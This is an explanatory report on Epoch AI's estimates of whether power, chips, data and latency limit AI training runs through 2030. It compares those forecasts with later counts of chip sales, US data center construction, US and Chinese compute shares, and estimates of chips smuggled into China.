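# Epoch AI's analyses of whether power or chips limit AI scaling

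## How the 2024 report estimated the limits on training runs

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures the computing power, chips, electricity, data and money used in artificial intelligence. One of its central findings is that developers of the largest AI models have roughly quadrupled the computing power they use for training every year, while mobile phone use doubled each year at its fastest. Much of the improvement in the models has come from this growth in computing power. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues asked whether the world could supply enough electricity, chips and data to sustain that growth through the end of the decade. They concluded that it probably could. They expected electric power to limit growth first and chip manufacturing second, but Epoch has since revised that ranking.

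A training run is the single long computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Researchers write these numbers in a short form, in which 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2e25, or ten thousand times as much. The largest runs in mid-2024 took about 5e25. Six more years of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest run to about 2e29, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI set out to judge whether a run of that size would be feasible.

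"Compute" means computing power, either the operations used on a model or the capacity of the chips that perform them. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, which performs up to 2e15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Since newer chips are faster, analysts convert any mixture of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

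The method is much the same for power and for chips. Epoch projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could gather for a single run, and calculated how many operations that share could perform before the run had to end. For chips, Epoch multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Epoch's example for 2024 started with two million H100s. A lab that held a quarter of them and trained for six months at 40% of peak speed could reach 6e27 FLOP. Epoch calculated the limits from data and latency differently, but also expressed them as the largest possible run.

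None of the inputs is known precisely, so Epoch gave each one a range and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. It linked some of the draws so that, for example, slow chip progress went with long training runs, because a developer loses little by training longer on its existing chips when chips improve slowly. Epoch reported the results as 80% intervals.

| Input | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Main uncertainty |
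|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Growth of US data centers and the part AI gets |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 | Growth of packaging and memory output |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million | How much images and video are worth |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million | How much data a model can process at once |

The 2e29 run falls within the ranges for power, chips and data, and below the fourth range. It is therefore likely but not certain, because the low ends of those three ranges fall short of it. Power has the lowest range, so Epoch expected it to limit training first. Even in 2024, though, Epoch thought power was the easier of the two tightest limits to raise. Many firms can build power plants, and the United States has added capacity on a large scale before. Chip factories require enormous capital and highly specialized labor,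 and few companies can run them.

### Chips

Making an AI chip takes three processes. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors on round slices of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

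Epoch AI judged in 2024 that packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than the supply of wafers did. One wafer yields about 28 H100s, so two million H100s would take about 71,000 wafers, or around 5% of TSMC's annual capacity on that generation of its technology. TSMC packaged 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, expected to more than double that within a year, and planned to increase it by 60% annually through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and forecasts for memory growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year. Epoch projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's.

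A single developer gets only some of the world's AI chips. Meta reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023, and Epoch estimated one leading lab's share at 10% to 40%. Part of that share goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a lab does best to use about as much compute to run a model as it used to train it. If training compute quadruples every year, four units train the next model for each unit that runs last year's, so training gets 80% of the lab's compute. Epoch's best guess for the richest company's share was 33%, so the largest training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips.

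The median estimate is a single training run of 9e29 FLOP on 100 million H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, that run would take a little over four months, near the middle of the two to nine months that Epoch allowed. The range around the median is 20 million to 400 million chips. Epoch also considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips from 2024 on, which raised the limit about tenfold.

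The same analysis also uses 100 million for a different quantity, the number of chips the whole world must have before one lab can train at 2e29 FLOP. Such a run takes 16 million H100s working for six months. Epoch rounded this up to 20 million, and if one lab can get no more than a fifth of the supply, the world needs 100 million. The median forecast is about four times that requirement, since if 100 million chips in a single run are 26% of the total, the total is close to 400 million.

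### Data and latency

The report estimated the data limit using Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Under this rule, developers use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Training takes roughly six operations per token per parameter. Since data and model size grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the data.

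The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion, excluding duplicates, or about 30 times as many. Training on 30 times the data calls for a model 30 times as large, so the run would need 900 times as much compute, or about 8e28 FLOP, which falls short of 2e29. If training compute grew fourfold each year, developers would exhaust web text in about five years.

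Images and video might make up the difference. Epoch estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. The 22-token figure is very rough. Epoch thought anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible, one published model, Chameleon-34B, uses 1,024 per image, and nobody knows how much images help a model to reason. The full range, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, spans a factor of 50. Because the size of a training run grows with the square of the data, that becomes a factor of several thousand in the size of the run, which is why the data row of the table has a much wider range than the others.

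Epoch left synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write to train other models, out of its numbers, which made its estimate of the data limit more cautious. Checking an answer often takes less effort than producing one, most clearly in mathematics and programming, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Epoch roughly estimated that this would double the compute needed for a training run. But models may degrade when they learn too much from their own output, and in 2024 no one had shown the method working at scale for the main phase of training.

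Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, however many chips are used. A model learns from its data in batches. Chips can process everything within a batch in parallel, but each batch has to wait for the one before it to update the model. Within a batch, the calculation also passes through the model's layers one after another, forward and then back. The minimum training time is therefore the delay per layer, times the number of layers, times the number of batches.

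Epoch started from a delay of about 14 microseconds for one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of these models, on eight linked chips. Each layer needs four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of 110 microseconds. With a slightly rounded-up delay and batches of 60 million tokens, the size that outsiders guess OpenAI used for GPT-4, the largest model trainable in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6e31 FLOP. In a real cluster, passing results between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the ceiling to 7e30 FLOP. Larger batches would raise the ceiling, but only up to a critical batch size, beyond which adding data to a batch improves training little. If that critical size grows with the model, as Epoch tentatively assumed, the ceiling falls in the range shown in the table, whose low end is fifteen times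 larger than a 2e29 FLOP run.

### The chip forecast against later counts

Epoch AI has since begun tracking chip sales, which gives it data to check its forecast. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* introduced a running count of the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch infers from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

The 2024 diagnosis has held up well. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then took its place, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Wafers may matter more in the future, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's newer 3nm manufacturing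 technology and AI will take a larger share of advanced capacity.

The 2024 report's forecast for packaging capacity was, if anything, too cautious. TSMC does not disclose its capacity, but the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Using midpoints, capacity grew by about 160% in 2024 and nearly 90% in 2025, well above the planned 60%.

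Total computing power provides a broader test of the 2024 report's assumptions. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate in 2023 was roughly sixfold, as Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that ChatGPT had created. An earlier Epoch AI fit gave 3.3 times a year because it covered the whole period since 2022, including that surge. The 2024 report assumed 30% to 100% more chips a year, each 44% faster. Together these imply growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year, and the observed 2.5 falls within that range. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

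Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts about 20 million H100-equivalents delivered to buyers by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5 times, the total will pass 100 million in 2027 and 400 million early in 2029. If sales only double each year, the total will still reach 400 million by the end of 2029. Judged by output alone, the 2024 report's estimate of the chip limit looks about right or a little low.

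The assumption about shares has proved less accurate. Epoch assumed that the richest company would have 33% of the world's chips, based on the chips Google owned. But Google rents many of them to customers and uses others to rank videos and advertisements. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI first with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind second with 1.6 million, though the margins of error overlap. About 16 million were in operation worldwide, so OpenAI's share was 11%, near the bottom of the 10% to 40% range.

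Labs also use less than 80% of their compute for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference. Denain and Wu describe the run that produces the finished model as the last step of a long exploration, which includes smaller experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to this earlier work. On these figures, one run gets perhaps 3% of the world's chips, compared with the 26% Epoch had allowed for.

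This weakens the estimate less than it seems to, because Epoch was estimating what a determined developer could bring together for one run, and a lab may well choose to concentrate its chips if it expects a large enough gain. Even if one run used only 3% of the world's chips, a run on 20 million chips would need a world total of about 670 million. The total would reach that level in the second half of 2029 if sales grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or late in 2030 if they doubled each year. Considering chips alone, a run of 2e29 FLOP therefore remains possible, but with much less room to spare than the median estimate of 9e29 suggested. The largest run Epoch AI has recorded, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP. If training runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach 2e29 a little over four years after that run.

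Labs can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a bigger share of its output. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, two labs that together held a fifth of the world's compute would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, a lab's compute could grow no faster than chip production.

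Serving users competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated supply by modeling Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with public weights, and corrected their calculations against 111 real test runs. They estimated that the world's chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text the model must read first, and that this capacity was growing 3.4 times a year. Demand was harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had one estimate of the total for all providers.

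The tenfold figure mixes small models with large ones, and cheaper models can meet much of the demand. Better hardware design has also increased supply. In November 2026, Jason Li estimated in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* series that capacity for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps) had grown 4.6 times over the past year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. Even the larger figure is less than half of tenfold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak times. A lab that is short of chips gives up revenue for every chip it moves from customers to a training run, and the 80% rule did not include that cost.

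### Whether anyone would pay

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated what was technically feasible and largely set aside whether anyone would pay for it. It estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost around $200 billion if the run lasted three months, and about half that if it lasted six. It argued briefly that someone might spend that much. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI that could replace even a fraction of their labor would justify investment in the trillions. Epoch explicitly did not address whether investors would believe in such an AI early enough to fund it.

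Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The labs pay for only part of this up front. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, and Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz projected in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* series that these five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. From then on, they would have to draw on savings or outside funding.

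Epoch AI now gives more weight to investor sentiment. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, lists a change in that sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to leave its trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. In 2026, Epoch AI calculated that once the leading labs have used up the slack in the world's supply, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You, who made the estimate, thought this possible only if AI had by then begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

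## Whether electricity limits AI growth in the United States

In August 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs sooner than chips would. By December 2025, it argued that power would delay American data centers by months rather than years. It had become more optimistic about how much electricity companies could find if they were willing to pay for it, but its estimates of how much AI needs had not fallen.

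### The 2024 calculation

Sevilla and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s. One H100 draws 700 watts. Its share of the networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power distribution brings the peak to 1,700 watts. Meta's cluster therefore needed about 27 megawatts, as much as 23,000 American households use on average.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger than Meta's, but Epoch expected it to need only about 200 times the power, for three reasons. Chips were doing about 28% more work per watt each year, so they would do four times as much by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the work per watt again. Training runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last about three times as long and need only a third of the power at any moment. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor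 of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and all the data centers in the United States were then using about 20 GW.

Epoch thought a single site could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 0.96 GW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly considering a 5 GW campus. Even that campus would need a training run of more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP.

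A company with data centers in several regions could draw on more power. Epoch estimated the capacity of all US data centers at about 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year, reaching 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch assumed a single training run would get 26% of the AI power, the same share as in its chip estimate. That gives 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

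A rough conversion, not made by Epoch, shows why power ranked as a tighter limit than chips. Epoch's median estimate of the chip limit was 100 million H100-equivalents. At 1.7 kilowatts each, they would draw 170 GW, or about 40 GW after a fourfold gain in efficiency. That is five times the 8 GW Epoch expected one developer to find. At that efficiency, 8 GW could run about 19 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number required for a 2e29 FLOP training run.

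The comparison is uneven, though, because Epoch counted chips worldwide but power only in the United States. The median forecast implies a world total of nearly 400 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 160 GW. If half were in the United States, they would need about 80 GW, which is still well above Epoch's 30 GW but less than three times as much.

### Spreading a run over many sites

In distributed training, several data centers train one model together, so a developer would not have to find all its power in one place. Each site processes part of every batch of data, and the sites exchange the resulting changes to the model before the next batch begins. Distance slows the exchange because signals take time to travel and each connection can carry only so much data per second.

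The time signals take to travel between data centers would hardly limit a training run. Sevilla and colleagues considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber joining the main American data centers. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each model update would need two trips. A developer could fit 240 million updates into 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6e31 FLOP, far more than the power supply would allow.

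The capacity of the connections between sites is a tighter limit. If each site had one 2024 network switch, which handles 51 terabits a second, sending the updates for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would cap the training run at 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches side by side, and switches are improving quickly. Epoch expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second by 2030, enough for training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

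In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov considered placing data centers beside 23 gas-fired power plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that it seldom uses. The largest plant, in Maryland, runs only when demand on the local grid peaks and produces about 2% of what it could in a year. The data centers would be joined by 4,800 km of fiber and have 10 GW of power in total. With 2025 chips, they could complete a training run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

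The design relies on large batches. Sevilla and Troynikov estimated from published experiments that a model of this size could learn efficiently from batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Each batch would take nearly five seconds to process, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange results, which is just enough time at 6,000 terabits a second. Even if computing stopped during the exchanges, they would add at most 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

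Companies have already tried distributed training on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on two data centers 1,000 km apart. Still, Epoch AI expected developers to prefer a single campus where they could get one. A network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits in many states, and a future training method might require more communication than the network could carry.

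Spreading a training run across smaller sites makes it easier to find spare power, but not necessarily easier to get permission to use it. Epoch reported that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and each of the 23 sites would exceed that size.

Whether developers will need such networks depends on how large training runs become. In August 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the largest runs at the time drew 100 to 150 megawatts. Training compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. The forecast assumed that each year hardware efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% and runs would lengthen by 10% to 20%. With figures near the middle of those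 ranges, power demand grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

Epoch's forecast is mostly above its 2024 estimate of 6 GW, partly because it now expected the length of training runs to grow more slowly. Many runs already lasted over 100 days, and a lab that trains for too long misses out on newer methods. A lab that will not train for longer needs more chips running at once, and so more power, to do the same work. If it settles for a smaller run instead, the forecast is too high. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes this as a forecast of demand and notes that supply might not meet it, especially at the upper end.

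### The argument for months, not years

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), a newsletter by Anson Ho and three colleagues, responds to the popular claim that China will win the AI race because it builds power plants faster. It points out that American power supply had been flat for decades, but electricity prices had barely risen after inflation. That suggests Americans had not wanted much more power, so the flat supply is poor evidence that the country cannot build more.

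Forecasts of the power American AI data centers would need by 2030 ranged from 30 to 80 GW. Ho and colleagues assumed 100 GW, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much over four or five years means growth of 2% to 3% a year, a rate last reached in the United States in the 1980s.

Epoch expected much of the power to come from natural gas. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three companies that dominate the gas turbine market, planned to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Solar panels could add another 200 GW if installation merely continued at its 2024 rate. Because solar panels don't generate power constantly, Epoch counted this as enough for only 40 GW of data centers.

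The third source was demand response, in which a data center cuts its power use when the grid is under strain. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose study Epoch relied on, estimated that the existing grid could support another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. That equals shutting down completely for 22 hours, but in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours. With cuts of 1%, the grid could support another 126 GW.

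In the newest data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so power would still be much cheaper than chips even if electricity prices tripled. A company that has spent billions on chips loses more by leaving them idle than by overpaying for electricity. This is why some companies have bought small turbines derived from jet engines. These can cost over 50% more than a standard gas plant, but they can be running in 18 to 24 months, while a large plant takes 36 to 48.

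Much of this was already in the 2024 report. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that building and running new gas plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the H100s they powered, or perhaps 40% with the chips of 2030. They also noted that the United States added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines took about ten years, grid connections about five and transformers up to two. Since nobody knew how much extra spending could shorten these waits, they assumed no more supply than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. They also asked how much power one developer could gather for one training run, while Ho and colleagues asked whether the country could power the whole industry.

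The two analyses therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the United States had 100 GW for AI and one run could use 26% of it, that run would get 26 GW. This is more than three times the 2024 estimate, but less than the 40 GW needed for the median chip ceiling. The full 100 GW would cover the 80 GW that half the world's chips would need. By Epoch's numbers, power and chips would be roughly equal limits in 2030. The argument that power is the weaker limit depends on power being easier to expand.

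Epoch AI made a similar judgment about a hypothetical government project in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, where it did not expect power to limit a 7.4 GW training run before chips did. The run could use one of the large sites already under way, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Raising the site's planned capacity to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. However, a government could requisition electricity from nearby plants, which a private company cannot do.

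### What willingness to pay can and cannot buy

The 200 GW turbine figure covers worldwide production, and American customers provided only 20% to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue. If they bought the same share of the turbines, the United States would get 40 to 80 GW. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity when demand peaks, which leaves 32 to 64 GW. Data centers would also compete with other customers for these turbines. GE Vernova reported that only a small portion of its backlog was for data centers and AI, though AI made up a larger part of recent orders in the industry.

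If AI companies got half the American turbines and the benefit of every new solar panel, they would have 56 to 72 GW. Most of the remaining 28 to 44 GW would have to come from demand response. Epoch doubted that anyone could know how demand response would work at that scale. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a version that could become compulsory, technology companies and data center operators objected.

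The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took nearly the opposite view. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and says the big cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. OpenAI funded the work and would benefit from the faster permits and federal support that CSIS recommends.

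American generating capacity grew by 172 GW from 2010 to about 2025, but planners discount each source by how likely it is to be available when demand peaks. PJM counts a coal plant at 84% of its capacity, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. CSIS found that capacity discounted in this way had stagnated and might even have fallen, leaving the country with effectively none to spare. At PJM's rate, Epoch's 200 GW of solar would support only 26 GW of data centers. New plants must also replace retiring ones before they can serve new customers.

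CSIS and Norris and colleagues can both be right, because CSIS counted capacity at peak demand and Norris and colleagues looked at the rest of the year. The country needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply for each added gigawatt of data centers that must have full power at every hour. But much of the existing system becomes available if data center operators accept interruptions in exchange for earlier grid connections.

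Grid connections pose a harder problem for Epoch's argument about cost. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centers. Before connecting a power plant or a large customer, a grid operator studies whether the lines can handle it and what upgrades they need. The median wait for power plants rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Developers file speculative and duplicate requests to hold places in the queue, and when one withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. In October 2025, data centers seeking connections in Texas had requested a total of 143.5 GW, while the record demand for the entire grid was 85.9 GW.

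These queues are mostly first come, first served, and joining one costs little. A company with expensive chips sitting idle has no simple way to pay for an earlier place. Works in Progress therefore proposes auctioning some of the places.

Epoch argues that companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. xAI did so in Memphis, where it could at first draw only 8 megawatts from the grid and installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. But this adds to the demand for turbines, and CSIS expected that a new gas plant ordered in 2025 would probably not run until 2030 or later. An AI company can pay more to get a turbine ahead of another buyer, but this doesn't increase the total supply of turbines until manufacturers expand.

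Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the BG2 podcast in 2025 that his problem was a shortage of power, not chips, and that he might end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He also spoke of a lack of "shells," which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains are empty data center buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. His remarks are good evidence that a lack of power was delaying the use of chips Microsoft had already secured. They don't show how long the delay would last, which is the point on which Epoch and the pessimists disagree.

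Epoch AI accepted that power was hard to get and that getting it often required unusual and expensive methods, but added that the companies complaining about this have an interest in pressing for cheaper electricity.

### Construction in 2026

The industry has found power faster than the 2024 report assumed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* series, AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. If half of that was in the United States, the country had already reached half of the 30 GW that Epoch had projected for 2030. That share is uncertain. In August 2025, Epoch and EPRI had estimated US capacity at only 5 GW, so part of the apparent increase may come from better counting.

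Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, gives more direct evidence about construction times. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Elliot Stewart and Ben Cottier used satellite images, permits and company statements to track its seven American sites. The sites are planned to total more than 9 GW by 2029, enough to run as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025. In April 2026, only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 0.3 GW. Epoch first estimated 0.6 GW, then halved the figure after a statement from Oracle.

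Abilene was by then somewhat late. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would pass 1 GW in July 2026, but by April Epoch expected the full 1.2 GW only in the last quarter of the year. A delay of a few months fits Epoch's prediction, although Epoch did not attribute this one to power. Among the data centers Epoch had tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

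Stargate's other sites had no computers running in April, and Epoch expected most of them to finish at the end of 2028. In response to the grid queues, at least three of the seven sites will use on-site gas plants, including a 2 GW plant in Texas and a 2.2 GW plant in New Mexico. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. If these two open on time, they will be strong evidence that companies can avoid the grid queue even for very large sites. Local opposition could delay some of the others. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents are fighting the site in Michigan.

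Forecasts from the power and insurance sectors are more pessimistic. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that American power projects completed in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicted that 50% to 60% of data center projects would take longer than the one to two years companies hope for. Many of these delays could still be a matter of months.

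Epoch's language has become a little more cautious. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the United States will "probably" meet the growing demand. He says that grid connections are already a bottleneck for companies, and that data centers would already be using demand response if it were easy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) also has not found that power has stopped the growth so far. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity demand rose 17% that year, and faster at those built for AI, even as bottlenecks tightened. The agency expects data centers' electricity use to double by 2030 and use at AI-focused data centers to triple.

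## How much AI computing power China and the United States have

Epoch AI argues that China lacks chips rather than electricity, an argument that depends on how many chips China has. China publishes little about its computing infrastructure, so Epoch has relied on indirect evidence from sales and financial reports, customs records, company announcements, court cases and satellite images. It has published three quite different figures for China's share of the world's AI compute.

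| Published | China | United States | What Epoch counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15% | About 75% | Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location |
| April 2026 | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five companies alone | Chips sold by the end of 2025, by owner |
| October 2026 | About 10% | 72% | Compute acquired since 2022, by location |

### Why the three figures differ

The 15% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch researchers wrote with outside colleagues. They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists for large AI systems, and found 501 that dated from 2019 to early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time it opened. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the team thought the split between countries was still broadly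 right. Google rarely reveals where it installs its own chips, which would make the American share too low. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who charted Epoch's data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch reached the 5% figure by assigning the chips in its running count of sales to buyers, partly from news of large purchases. It attributed to China Huawei's Ascend chips and the chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to comply with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together own less compute than any one of the leading American cloud companies. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch left smuggled chips out of this count.

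According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% figure relies on customs records. Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch can trace the chips from Taiwan to the countries that import them, then add the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and puts China's share at 18% by number of chips. If China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

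Smuggling could account for most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000. Together, these make about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world total. The share would be roughly 7% at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 14% at the high end.

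This explanation works only if smuggled chips appear in customs records, and some apparently do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers the mismatch consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't prove that smuggling occurred.

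### How Epoch estimated smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025 (90% range). Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the compute in China at the median estimate, and most of it at the top of the range.

Epoch estimated the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legal supply chain and by counting those that reached buyers in China. For the first estimate, it collected 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed,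 a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers there, though they evidently believe that most of the chips arrived. Epoch assumed that between half and all of them did, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

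Epoch's central guess was that about 25% of all smuggling had come to light, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, but Epoch discounted the doubtful cases and arrived at a median of about 530,000. The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate, and Epoch acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether the rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

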